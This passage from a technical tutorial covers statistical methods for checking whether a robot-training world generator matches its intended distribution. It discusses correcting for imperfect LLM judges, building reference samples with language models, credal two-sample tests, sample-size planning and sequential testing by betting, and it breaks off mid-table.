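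If the company assumes the labels are correct, it compares 140 dark worlds with an expected 100. The difference is 4.2 standard deviations, and the p-value is below 0.0001. The company would reject the generator because of the judge's errors.

We can derive the correction by writing down where the judge's positive labels come from. If θ is the true share of dark worlds, the share a that the judge labels dark is, on average,

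a = Se × θ + (1 − Sp) × (1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (a + Sp − 1)/(Se + Sp − 1),

which is (0.14 + 0.95 − 1)/0.85 = 0.106 here. Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

For a significance test, adjusting the target for the judge's errors is easier. If exactly 10% of worlds were dark, the judge would label 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 13.5% of them dark. The observed 14% is only 0.46 standard deviations above that (p is about 0.64). The same adjustment works for site labels. If a judge labels a fifth of warehouses as offices and makes no other mistakes, a perfect generator will appear to make 50% homes, 34% offices and 16% warehouses. The company should test the judge's counts against those shares, because with 1,000 worlds a test against the intended 50/30/20 would reject the perfect generator (p is about 0.001).

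*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that a judge overstates true shares below (1 − Sp)/(2 − Se − Sp) and understates those above it. The company's judge has a turning point of one third, so it would overstate the share of dark worlds and understate a 50% share of homes.

Correcting for classifier error makes little difference when the true share is near the turning point, where false positives and false negatives cancel out. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a study of security flaws in add-on packages for AI agents, used 200 labeled packages to estimate its classifier's sensitivity at 82.5% and its specificity at 94.2%. The turning point for that classifier is about 25%, so the correction moved the share of flawed packages only from 26.1% to 26.5%. If the true share were 10%, the same classifier would flag 13.5% of packages.

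Low sensitivity is most harmful when testing a claim that something never occurs. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge that screens conversations with transaction agents and estimated its recall (sensitivity) at about 0.2 for patterns of defects. On one dataset the judge flagged no defects at all. The paper concludes that a rate near zero from such a judge is uninformative. If the robot company's judge detected one stairwell in five and found none in 200 worlds, more than 7% of worlds could still contain one.

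### Estimating the judge's errors

The company has to estimate Se and Sp by having people label worlds the judge has also labelled. Suppose people label 100 worlds dark and 100 lit, and the judge gets 90 of the dark worlds and 95 of the lit ones right. The estimate of 10.6% then has a 95% margin of error of 5.2 percentage points, compared with 2.5 if Se and Sp were known exactly. Even a million more judge labels would reduce the margin only to 4.6 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 human labels.

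Lee and colleagues derive an approximate rule for dividing a fixed number of human labels. For a highly accurate judge, the ratio of lit to dark worlds labeled should be about (1/a − 1) × √((1 − Sp)/(1 − Se)). With the company's numbers, this ratio is 4.3, so people should label about 163 lit worlds and 37 dark ones, which reduces the margin to 4.5 points. Lit worlds need more labels because nine out of ten worlds are lit, so a small error in the estimate of Sp has a large effect.

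In simulations with 1,000 judge labels, 200 human labels, a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, Lee and colleagues' intervals contained the true share about 95% of the time. Intervals based on the raw judge labels almost never did, except at a few values of the true share.

A proper test also has to allow for the uncertainty in Se and Sp. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives a test for showing that a failure rate is below a limit, such as "fewer than 10% of worlds are dark". It first calculates the share of worlds the judge would label dark if exactly 10% were dark, which is 13.5% here. It then lowers that figure by a margin that includes the variance from the human-labelled set. With 1,000 judge labels and the 200 human labels above, the company can conclude that the claim holds only if the judge labels fewer than 9.8% of worlds dark. A generator with 5% dark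 worlds would pass about 60% of the time. If Se and Sp were known exactly, the threshold would be 11.7% and the same generator would almost always pass.

Human labels alone can work better than combining them with a judge's labels. Lee and colleagues compare using the same number of human labels to estimate the judge's errors or to estimate the share directly. Even with unlimited judge labels, a judge that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of world gives a more precise estimate only if the true share is between about 17% and 83%. Such a judge would help estimate the share of warehouses, but not the share of dark worlds. Lee and colleagues also tested seven judge models on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two chatbot answers. None was accurate enough to beat human labels alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, the smaller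 GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

These results concern text, and choosing the better of two answers is more subjective than judging whether the lights are on. There is less evidence about judges of generated worlds. The PAWBench judge disagreed with people on nearly a fifth of clearly labelled videos, but it had to identify how a physical event ended, which is harder than judging brightness. The company should measure its judge's accuracy separately for each claim, because a judge that recognises darkness may be poor at estimating aisle widths.

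### When the judge's errors change

The correction works only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new worlds as on the worlds people labelled. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured how much these rates vary, using the index J = Se + Sp − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose labels carry no information. The judges marked two language models' answers to exam questions from MMLU-Pro. In biology, one judge had a J of 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's. In mathematics, the values for another judge were 0.64 and 0.67.

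Because the correction divides by J, mistakes in a judge's estimated error rates have a larger effect when the judge is weak. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, reusing the same error estimates for both models made the better model appear worse, with high apparent confidence. In a simulation where J differed by 0.3 between models, the corrected comparison was further from the truth than the raw one.

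A new version of a world generator could cause the same trouble. Suppose its images are murkier and the judge's specificity falls from 0.95 to 0.90. If 10% of the worlds are dark, the judge will label 18% of them dark, and correcting with the old error rates will give an estimate of 15.3%. The company would then change a generator that already makes the intended 10%.

A judge's errors can also vary within one collection. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows that the correction goes wrong if some items are harder to judge than others and the human-labelled set contains them in the wrong proportions. If the judge mistakes windowless warehouses for dark ones and people label only homes, the estimate of Sp will be too high. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had to rely on a similar assumption. Its judge, which decides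 whether two review comments on a scientific paper are similar, had a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968. The labelled pairs all came from comparisons involving AI reviewers, and the paper acknowledges that these rates were not tested on pairs of human reviewers.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines human and judge labels without estimating Se and Sp. The company draws a random sample of worlds, has the judge label all of them and has people label some. It then takes the share of worlds to which the judge gives a particular label, among those without human labels, and subtracts the judge's average error on the worlds that people also labeled. For example, say the judge labels 14% of the 1,000 worlds without human labels as dark. On the other 200 worlds, the judge labels 29 as dark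 and people label 22 as dark. The estimate is then 14% − (14.5% − 11%) = 10.5%.

A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human share and adds only part of the judge's information:

estimate = human share + λ × (judge's share on the 1,000 − judge's share on the 200).

With λ = 0 the judge has no influence, and with λ = 1 the formula gives ordinary PPI. The company chooses the λ that minimizes the variance, here about 0.56, which gives an estimate of 10.7%.

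Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples PPI has a smaller variance than the correction with Se and Sp. They also prove that, for yes-or-no labels, PPI++ with the best λ is as precise as any method can be without further assumptions. The table applies their variance formulas to the company's judge, with 1,000 worlds labelled only by the judge, 200 randomly chosen worlds labelled by both, and a true share of 10.6%.

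| Method | Average estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge labels, uncorrected | 14.0% | ±2.2 points |
| Human labels only | 10.6% | ±4.3 points |
| Correction with Se and Sp | 10.6% | ±4.5 points |
| PPI | 10.6% | ±3.9 points |
| PPI++ | 10.6% | ±3.1 points |

The uncorrected labels give the narrowest margin of error, but their estimate is wrong. People would have to label about 380 worlds instead of 200 to get a margin of 3.1 points from human labels alone.

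Lee and colleagues point out that PPI requires the human-labelled worlds to have the same share of dark worlds as the rest. Suppose people label the 100 dark and 100 lit worlds from before. The judge labels 95 of the 200 dark, which is 47.5% instead of 50%, so PPI adds 2.5 points to 14% and gives 16.5%. The correction with Se and Sp still gives 10.6%, because it measures the judge's errors separately for dark and lit worlds. PPI++ is the better choice when people label a fresh random sample from the current generator. If the company has only an older set of labels or one with extra dark worlds, it should use the correction with Se and Sp, after checking on a few new worlds that the judge's errors have not changed.

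### Properties that the designers left out

Even with perfect labels, these tests cover only what the designers wrote down. The company's brief does not mention kitchens, so a generator could put the same kitchen in every home and pass every test derived from the brief. The brief also does not specify whether forklifts move, how many doors a room has or what the robot is supposed to fetch.

The claims also don't specify how the properties combine, so the earlier generator that makes every dark world a warehouse would meet the claims about sites and lighting. This gap grows quickly with the number of properties. Ten yes-or-no properties have 1,024 combinations, and specifying their shares takes 1,023 numbers, since the shares must add up to 100%. The rates of the individual properties provide only ten.

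Designers can write more claims, but only about properties that occur to them. If they had scans of even a few dozen real homes, comparing those scans with the generated homes would reveal the repeated kitchen, even though nobody had thought to write "kitchens should differ".

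## Building a reference sample from prompts, experts or models

Designers who have no scans of real buildings can build a stand-in for P, called R, and run a two-sample test against it. The test compares Q with R, so what the result implies about P depends on where R came from.

### Whose distribution the test uses

| Stand-in | Whose distribution it represents | Errors that a test can miss |
|---|---|---|
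| Worlds the designers build | The designers' own habits | Habits that the generator shares |
| Generated worlds the designers approve | The generator's, minus the rejected worlds | A wrong mix, and any kind of world the generator never makes |
| Existing human-made environments | Their makers', for whatever purpose they had | Differences between that purpose and the robot's job, if the generator learned from the same environments |
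| Worlds a language model describes | The language model's idea of a typical world | Biases that both models learned from similar data |
| Output of a second generator | The second generator's | Biases that both generators share |

Having designers approve generated worlds takes less work than having them build worlds, but it makes a weak reference sample. Suppose the company's generator makes 55% homes, 35% offices and 10% warehouses, and the designers look through 1,000 worlds and keep the 90% that seem realistic. They judge each world individually, so if they are equally strict about every type of site, the approved worlds will have the same mix, and a test of generated against approved worlds will pass. They could instead approve worlds until they have 250 homes, 150 offices and 100 warehouses, but these quotas correct only the site shares. The approved homes would still all have the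 same kitchen if every generated home did.

Worlds that the designers build themselves can include things the generator never makes. They take much longer to build, so the sample will be small, and someone who builds 50 warehouses will probably reuse a few layouts.

Many environments already exist, but their makers built them for other purposes. The indoor-scene generators discussed earlier were trained on 3D-FRONT, a collection of designed interiors. A generator that matched 3D-FRONT perfectly might still make rooms tidier than the homes where the robot will work.

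### References that share the generator's mistakes

Suppose the designers want kitchen islands in 20% of homes, but the generator puts them in 60%. The designers ask a language model to describe 500 typical homes as a reference sample, and 60% of those have islands too. The generated homes match the reference sample, so the test is unlikely to reject. If an engineer then corrects the generator to 20%, the test will start to reject.

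There is good evidence that language models share mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, pairs of models picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, against 33% expected by chance. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found signs of shared confident errors between GPT-4.1 and Claude models, though on only 46 questions.

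Kim and colleagues also used some models to grade other models' answers. Each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. It underrated models that were more accurate. Similarly, a reference built by a language model could make a test miss errors in a generator from the same company and penalise a generator that is closer to P than the reference is.

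It is less clear how alike models are when a prompt has no single right answer, such as a request for a home. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) sent 100 open-ended prompts to many language models and reported strikingly similar responses from different model families, some sharing whole phrases. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) objects that the study used responses to unrelated prompts as its baseline. Two answers to the same prompt resemble each other even if they express different ideas, and 20% to 32% of such pairs exceeded the original paper's similarity threshold. Pairs of actual responses exceeded it two to three times as often. The critique leaves open whether the effect is real. If two generators make similar "cosy homes", a designer should likewise use the similarity between cosy homes that people built as the baseline.

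None of these studies compared world generators, but they are reason enough not to treat agreement between two models as confirmation. MMD gives a way to express the problem, because it obeys the triangle inequality:

MMD(P, Q) ≤ MMD(P, R) + MMD(R, Q).

A test against the stand-in estimates only the last term. With scans of even 40 real homes, the company can roughly estimate MMD(P, R) for homes and drop the stand-in if the distance is large. Using a reference model from a different family than the generator may also help, though Kim and colleagues' results suggest that it will not remove the problem.

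### Language models as samplers

A language model can produce a poor reference sample even when it can state the right proportions. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compared three ways of getting a distribution of opinions from a model: reading off the probabilities it assigned to each answer, having it write a sequence of 30 answers, and having it state the percentages. The study measured the total variation distance between each resulting distribution and the answers of real groups of people.

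For GPT-4, the distance was 0.229 for stated percentages, 0.278 for sequences and 0.550 for the model's own probabilities. A uniform distribution over the answers gave 0.363, so it was more accurate than the model's own probabilities, which determine what the model outputs when it answers one question at a time. Part of the gap between sequences and stated percentages is due to chance, since 30 draws from the true distribution were 0.115 away from it on average.

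Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, gave GPT-4o the target probabilities and asked for one draw per call. With targets of 50%, 30% and 20%, the same as the robot company's site mix, 200 calls produced about 98%, 2% and 1%. A reference sample made this way would be almost all homes. A generator that made only homes would pass a test against it (comparing 200 homes out of 200 with 196 out of 200 in the reference gives p of about 0.12), while a generator with the intended mix would fail.

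Across five target distributions, eight ways of prompting for single draws gave average distances from the target of 0.43 to 0.52. When the model instead described the distribution in one response, the distance was 0.03. Raising the temperature, which flattens the model's probabilities, does not fix the single draws. For a 70/30 split, the logarithms of the two probabilities should differ by ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, but on some targets they differed by 14 or more. Temperature divides this gap, so reducing a gap of 14 to 0.85 would take a temperature of about 17, and the highest available is 2.

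Jang and colleagues trace much of the failure to post-training, which turns a model that predicts text into an assistant. In the OLMo-2 family, whose developers released the model from every stage, the average distance rose from 0.236 before post-training to 0.442 after it. The models without post-training weren't reliable samplers either.

*Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 15 distributions. When each of 1,000 numbers came from a separate call, ten models failed the statistical test on every distribution. When the models wrote all 1,000 numbers in one response, the median pass rate was 7% and the best was 40%. A model with its earlier draws in context can correct for them, but it drifts over long sequences. With 1,000 draws, the test also rejects some samples with fairly small deviations, so the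 pass rates make the samples look worse than they are. Jang and colleagues' distances do not have this problem.

In one of Zhao and colleagues' tasks, which is close to describing worlds, six models each wrote 1,000 image-generator prompts about a person wearing a coat, one per call. The instructions gave target distributions for gender, ethnicity, height and coat colour, and the models systematically violated the demographic targets. A model that writes 200 world prompts, such as "a dim warehouse with two forklifts", may depart from the intended mix in the same way before any generator runs.

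Training can reduce the error. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, reward a model with the witness function from MMD. If a group of G answers contains the answer x, that answer receives

A = 2(q(x) − p̂(x)),

where q(x) is the target probability of x and p̂(x) is its share among the other G − 1 answers. Suppose the target is 50% homes, 30% offices and 20% warehouses, and the model writes 60 homes, 3 offices and 1 warehouse. Each home gets 2(0.5 − 59/63) = −0.87, each office +0.54 and the warehouse +0.40, so training makes homes rarer. A single score for the whole group would not work, because the training method subtracts the group's average reward and would leave zero for every answer.

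Arabi and colleagues trained a small model, which cut the probability it gave to heads from 68% to 4.1% for a coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time. On kinds of distribution not in its training, the median distance from the target, beyond what chance would cause, was still 0.38.

A simpler solution is to have code sample the attributes. A script picks "warehouse" with probability 0.2 and "dark" with probability 0.1, and the model only writes a world that fits. This guarantees the requested probabilities for everything the script samples, but the designers still have to supply the right numbers, and a model may be wrong if they ask it for them. Jang and colleagues found that when GPT-4o had to estimate the distribution of survey answers without being given it in the prompt, its stated percentages were 0.22 away from the real answers on average. The model also chooses everything the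 script leaves out, such as the kitchen layout.

### Prompt weights and the worlds each prompt yields

Some designers have neither a sample nor a description, only a list of prompts. If π(x) is the intended share of prompt x and P(y | x) is the distribution of worlds y that a good generator would make from it, the intended distribution gives each pair of prompt and world the probability

π(x) × P(y | x).

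The generated distribution can differ in either factor, and the two call for different tests.

To check the weights, the company records which prompt produced each world in the final training set and compares the counts with π in a chi-square test. It should count the worlds after verification because filtering changes the weights, as in the earlier example where warehouses failed more often than other sites.

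Checking P(y | x) requires reference worlds for each prompt. Pooling worlds from all the prompts can hide errors, just as pooling over the robot's actions hid the forklifts' reversed reactions. If half the prompts request a dark home and half request a lit one, and the generator swaps them, half the homes in the pooled sample are still dark.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, solved a similar problem for language models. Many companies sell access to the same openly available model, but some may run a compressed or otherwise altered version without telling customers. A customer can send the same prompts to the service and to the original model, and test whether the responses have the same distribution. The kernel is

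k((x, y), (x′, y′)) = k̃(y, y′) if x = x′, and 0 otherwise,

where y and y′ are responses to the prompts x and x′, and k̃ is a kernel for responses. It ignores all pairs that came from different prompts, so the swapped homes would no longer cancel out. Inserting it into the three-term formula gives

MMD² = Σₓ π(x)² × MMD²(P(· | x), Q(· | x)).

Gao and colleagues describe this as an average over prompts, which is correct up to a constant factor when all prompts are equally common, as in their experiments. Otherwise, each prompt counts in proportion to the square of its frequency. If 45% of worlds come from a prompt for a lit home and 2% from a prompt for a dark warehouse, the home counts about 500 times as much, not 22 times. Designers who care about rare prompts should calculate the squared MMD for each prompt and average the results with weights they choose. They should also shuffle labels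 only within a prompt, so that a difference in weights cannot cause a rejection.

The test uses a kernel, k̃, that counts the positions at which two responses have the same token (a word or part of a word). With 25 prompts and an average of ten responses per prompt, it had a median power of 77.4% against compressed and watermarked versions of five models. Kernels that can in theory detect any difference needed more data, because long responses almost never match exactly in small samples.

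However, the simpler kernel depends only on how often each token occurs at each position. A world kernel that counts matching features would have the same weakness, and would give an MMD of zero for the generator that makes the right share of dark worlds but makes all of them warehouses. A Gaussian kernel on the features avoids this.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services and found that 11 differed from the models they claimed to offer. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied their test to unofficial resellers of language models, and warns that a pass doesn't certify the service because the test covers only the evaluated samples. A company that tests 200 prompts likewise learns only about those prompts. Worlds from the same prompt resemble each other, so ten worlds from each of 200 prompts don't amount to 2,000 independent worlds.

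### One test per prompt or one for all

Testing each prompt separately shows which prompts fail, but with 200 prompts the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/200 = 0.00025. With five reference and five generated worlds per prompt, the p-value of an MMD permutation test cannot fall below 0.008, so no prompt can fail. With ten of each, the test can detect only large differences.

Combining the prompts gives a test far more power to detect a small error that many of them share. Suppose the generator shifts the amount of clutter by 0.3 standard deviations for every prompt, up for half of them and down for the rest. With ten worlds on each side, the difference for one prompt is only about 0.67 standard errors, too small to detect reliably. A pooled test that ignores the prompts finds no change in average clutter because the shifts cancel. But if the company squares the 200 standardised differences and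 adds them up, the expected total is 290, against 200 for a correct generator, whose total would exceed 234 only 5% of the time. This combined test would detect the error about 98% of the time. Averaging the squared MMD over prompts works the same way, so the company can run the combined test first and then look at the prompts with the largest distances.

### A brief that leaves the proportions open

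Gao and colleagues had two acceptable references, because a service could reasonably run the original model at either of two levels of numerical precision. They tested each service against both and rejected it only if both p-values were below the threshold. If a service matches one of the references, the test against that reference wrongly rejects it at most 5% of the time at a threshold of 0.05, so the two tests can't both reject it more often than that.

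Designers can use this rule when a brief allows a few specific mixes, but not when it allows a range. Suppose the brief is "mostly homes, some offices", and the designers accept anything from 50% to 90% homes. They build one reference sample with 50% homes and another with 90%. A generator that makes 70% homes differs from both and fails, although its mix is in the middle of the range.

A credal set solves this problem. It is a set of distributions, any of which is compatible with what is known. Chau, Schrab and colleagues (2025), in *Credal Two-Sample Tests of Epistemic Uncertainty*, consider sets that consist of every mixture of a few distributions from which samples exist. In the example, a mixture that draws from the 50/50 sample with probability η and from the 90/10 sample with probability 1 − η has a share of homes of

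0.5η + 0.9(1 − η) = 0.9 − 0.4η.

As η goes from 0 to 1, the share of homes falls from 90% to 50%. The designers should mix these two end samples rather than a sample of only homes and a sample of only offices, because mixtures of those could contain any share of homes from 0% to 100%. If the remaining worlds could be offices or warehouses in any proportion, the designers would need four end samples: 50% homes and 50% offices, 50% homes and 50% warehouses, 90% homes and 10% offices, and 90% homes and 10% warehouses.

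The credal specification test has the null hypothesis that Q is in the set, meaning that some value of η reproduces the generated distribution. It takes four steps:

1. Split each sample, including the generated one, into a part for estimation and a part for testing.
2. On the estimation parts, find the η that minimises the squared MMD between the generated worlds and the mixture. The squared MMD is a quadratic function of the weights, so a standard solver finds the minimum.
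3. Draw a reference sample from the testing parts using that η. Each world comes from the 50/50 sample with probability η and from the 90/10 sample otherwise.
4. Run an ordinary MMD permutation test between this reference sample and the generated worlds kept for testing.

If the kernel depends only on the type of site, the squared MMD is twice the squared difference between the generated and reference shares of homes. A generator with 70% homes has a squared MMD of 0 at η = 0.5. For one with 40% homes, the smallest squared MMD is 2 × 0.1² = 0.02, at η = 1.

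### Why an even split rejects too often

Chau and colleagues show that using half of each sample for estimation makes the test reject correct generators too often. The estimated η is never exactly right, so the mixture in step 3 differs slightly from Q even when Q is in the set. More data shrinks the error in η but also makes the test more sensitive. They prove that the error changes the scaled test statistic by an amount of order √(nₜ/nₑ), where nₑ is the number of worlds per sample used for estimation and nₜ the number used for testing. If the company always splits its data in half, this ratio stays the same, so collecting more data does not remove the effect.

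In the site example, a single "is it a home?" label has variance v = 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The difference between the shares of homes in the two test samples has a variance of 2v/nₜ from chance, which the permutation test accounts for. The error in η adds roughly v/nₑ, which the test does not account for, so the true variance is larger by a factor of 1 + nₜ/(2nₑ). With an even split the factor is 1.5, and a test with an intended Type I error of 5% rejects a correct generator about 11% of the time, whether there are 500 worlds or 500,000.

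The remedy is to let the estimation share grow with the sample. Chau and colleagues recommend choosing the split so that nₜ/nₑ = nₑ^(−1/4). With 500 worlds per sample, 409 go to estimation and 91 to testing, and the Type I error in the example falls to about 6.3%. With 5,000, the split is 4,455 to 545, and the error is about 5.7%. In their simulations with mixtures of three Gaussians, the even split kept rejecting too often as the samples grew, while the recommended split rejected slightly too often at first and then settled at 5%.

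This reduces the test's power. If the company's generator makes 40% homes, the test detects the error only about 27% of the time with 91 worlds on each side, and about 61% with 250. A binomial test on 500 labelled worlds of whether homes make up at least half would almost always detect it. The company should therefore test the site shares directly and use the credal test for what labels can't cover, such as whether homes and offices look and work as they should when their proportions are free to vary. It also needs scans of 700 homes and 300 offices to build two separate end samples of 500 worlds each.

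### Reading a pass

A pass means that the test detected no difference between the generated worlds and at least one mixture in the credal set, which may not be the mix the designers would have chosen. To help check this, the company can convert the fitted η into a share of homes. If η is 0.05, the best-fitting mixture has 88% homes, and the designers may realise that they meant more than 12% when they said "some offices".

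The mixtures can differ only in their proportions of the end samples. If all the scanned homes are cluttered, every home in every mixture is cluttered too, and a generator that makes tidy homes will fail the test even if the brief does not mention clutter. To let clutter vary, the designers would have to add end samples with tidy homes.

Each added source makes the test more lenient, or at least no stricter. Suppose five experts each build 100 worlds to illustrate the brief, and the company accepts any mixture of the five samples. If one expert misunderstood the brief and built only offices, the accepted mixtures include one with no homes. Chau and colleagues acknowledge that a single outlying source can enlarge a credal set in this way, so they recommend judging the quality of such sources before including them. They also note the paradox that collecting more evidence can increase the uncertainty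 the set represents.

The company can also represent the generator's output as a credal set. It generates one sample from its home prompts and another from its office prompts, and the set contains every mixture of the two distributions, since reweighting the prompts could produce any of them. The null hypothesis of Chau and colleagues' plausibility test is that this set overlaps with the acceptable one. If the test rejects, reweighting the prompts is probably not enough, and the company has to change the prompts or the generator.

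## How many worlds to sample, and how to keep testing as the generator changes

Designers usually test each new version of a generator, so they must decide how many worlds to sample each time and how to avoid false alarms from repeated testing.

### Planning the sample size

The number of worlds that a test needs depends on the effect size, which is the size of the difference relative to the natural variation between worlds. For a numerical feature such as aisle width, the effect size d is the difference between the two means divided by the standard deviation. A one-sided test at the 0.05 threshold has 80% power with about

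n = 2(1.645 + 0.842)²/d² = 12.4/d²

independent worlds in each sample. (A standard normal variable exceeds 1.645 in 5% of draws and 0.842 in 20%.) A shift of 0.3 standard deviations takes about 140 worlds on each side, and a shift half as large takes 550.

The same reasoning gives sample sizes for shares. Suppose the robot company wants 20% warehouses and the generator makes fewer.

| True share of warehouses | Worlds needed to test against the stated 20% | Worlds needed in each sample without a stated share |
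|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | 160 |
| 15% | 370 | 710 |
| 18% | 2,400 | 4,800 |
| 19% | 9,800 | 19,400 |

For m scans and n generated worlds, the random error depends on 1/m + 1/n, so comparing the company's 500 scans with 4,500 worlds is about as informative as comparing 900 with 900. Generating more worlds could at best match a comparison of 1,000 with 1,000. Testing the worlds against the scans therefore cannot reliably detect a two-percentage-point shortage of warehouses, but testing them against the stated warehouse share can.

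For MMD or a classifier test there is seldom a simple formula, and the company can simulate the test instead:

1. Choose the smallest difference that would matter, such as 15% warehouses instead of 20%.
2. Draw two artificial samples from the described scans, one with the intended mix and one with the altered mix. To imitate a defect within sites, edit the descriptions, for instance by subtracting 20 cm from every aisle.
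3. Run the whole planned test on the two samples, including any kernel selection, classifier training and shuffling.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 1,000 times. The share of rejections estimates the power, with a standard error of 1.3 percentage points if the power is 80%.
5. Repeat the exercise with the intended mix on both sides. If clearly more than 5% of runs reject, the procedure has a fault.
6. Change the number of worlds until the power is high enough.

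These simulations treat the scans as all of P, so they leave out any variety in P that the scans lack. Drawing 500 worlds from a pool of 50 also produces many exact copies, which can distort a kernel test with a small bandwidth.

### What concentration bounds guarantee

A concentration bound limits how far an estimate can stray from the true value, whatever the distributions are. Xu, Liu and Sutherland (2026), in *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing*, give one for the version of squared MMD that includes each world's similarity to itself. For a kernel with values between 0 and 1, the estimate from n pairs of worlds exceeds the true squared MMD by more than

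2/n + 4√(log(1/δ)/n)

with probability at most δ. With 500 pairs and δ = 0.05, this margin is 0.31. If the kernel is 1 for two worlds of the same type of site and 0 otherwise, a generator that makes 55% homes, 35% offices and 10% warehouses has a squared MMD of only 0.015. Shrinking the margin to 0.015 would take more than 200,000 worlds on each side.

We can get a far smaller number by bounding the MMD instead of its square:

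1. If P = Q, the average estimate of MMD is at most √(2/n).
2. Replacing one world changes the estimate by at most √2/n. McDiarmid's inequality, which applies when no single observation matters much, then implies that the estimate exceeds its average by more than √(2 log(1/δ)/n) with probability at most δ.
3. Setting δ = 0.05 and adding the two terms gives a rejection threshold of 3.86/√n, which needs no permutations.
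4. If P and Q differ, the average estimate is at least the true MMD. Setting δ = 0.2 in the same inequality shows that the power is at least 80% if the true MMD is at least 3.86/√n + 1.79/√n = 5.66/√n.

The company therefore needs at most 32/MMD² worlds in each sample, or about 2,100 for the site mix above. A permutation test with the same kernel needs roughly 350. The bound is higher because it has to hold for the worst possible distributions, so a company with no data to simulate from can safely use it as an upper limit.

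It applies only if the designers fix the kernel and the features before they see the worlds. Ni and Huo (2024), in *A Uniform Concentration Inequality for Kernel-Based Two-Sample Statistics*, prove a bound that holds for a whole class of feature transformations at once, such as linear projections or neural networks. Their bound still applies when designers tune the features on the same data, but its margin grows with the complexity of the class.

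### Worlds that share a prompt

All of these numbers assume independent worlds. When worlds share a prompt or seed, the within-prompt correlation ρ measures how much they resemble each other. It is the share of a feature's total variance that lies between prompts. If K prompts each yield b worlds and the feature has variance σ², the variance of the overall average is

(σ²/(Kb)) × (1 + (b − 1)ρ).

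The second factor is the design effect, which arises because each world has covariance ρσ² with each of the b − 1 other worlds from its prompt. Dividing the number of worlds by the design effect gives the number of independent worlds that would estimate the average equally well. The table shows four ways to generate 1,000 worlds with ρ = 0.3.

| Prompts | Worlds per prompt | Design effect | Equivalent independent worlds |
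|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 15.7 | 64 |
| 100 | 10 | 3.7 | 270 |
| 200 | 5 | 2.2 | 455 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |

With 20 prompts, even unlimited worlds would be equivalent to at most 20/0.3 ≈ 67 independent ones, so the company should write more prompts before it generates more worlds from each. The correlation between worlds from the same prompt differs by feature. For example, a prompt that mentions darkness may completely determine the lighting (ρ near 1) but barely constrain the aisle width.

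The design effect applies when the 20 prompts are a random sample from a larger set. If they are the complete list the company will ever use, in the right proportions, variation between prompts is part of the intended mix, and only variation within prompts adds error. The 1,000 worlds then give about as much precision as 1,400 independent ones.

Suppose the reference and generated samples each have 20 random prompts with 50 worlds per prompt, and the company ignores the dependence between worlds from the same prompt and shuffles them individually. The real standard error is about four times the one that the shuffling implies, so a two-sided test of means at the 0.05 threshold rejects a correct generator about 62% of the time.

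The company can fix this as it would for worlds that share a floor plan, by shuffling whole prompts and moving all 50 worlds from a prompt together. This leaves more than 100 billion relabellings. With three prompts on each side there would be only 20, however many worlds came from each prompt. Each prompt's group also needs the same number of worlds, or the groups in one sample will look different from those in the other even if P = Q. If both samples used the same prompts, the company should instead shuffle the worlds within each prompt.

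### Testing every week

Suppose the company tests its generator every week on fresh worlds, and the generator is always correct. At the 0.05 threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 independent tests is 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%. If the company plans exactly 20 tests, it can use the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0025, but it needs about 2.15 times as many worlds per test to keep 80% power.

Adding data to an inconclusive test causes the same problem. Xu and colleagues describe a drug trial that finds no significant effect with 100 participants, so the researchers test again with 200. The second test no longer has its stated error rate, because the researchers would have stopped if the first had rejected. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who keeps checking the p-value as data arrive is certain to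 reject a true null hypothesis eventually.

### Testing by betting

Some tests allow the company to look after every world. Shekhar and Ramdas (2021), in *Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting*, treat the test as a game in which a bettor starts with a wealth of 1. In each round, the bettor picks a function gₜ with values between −1/2 and 1/2 and a stake λₜ between −1 and 1. Only then does the bettor see a reference world xₜ and a generated world yₜ. The wealth becomes

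Kₜ = Kₜ₋₁ × (1 + λₜ(gₜ(xₜ) − gₜ(yₜ))).

If P = Q, the gap gₜ(xₜ) − gₜ(yₜ) averages zero whatever the bettor chose, so no strategy can make the wealth grow on average. Ville's inequality implies that the wealth then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The company can therefore check the wealth after every pair, reject as soon as it reaches 20, and keep the Type I error at or below 5%.

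Suppose the designers suspect a shortage of warehouses. They set g to 1/2 for a warehouse and −1/2 for any other site, and always stake 0.4.

| Pair | Reference world | Generated world | Gap | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
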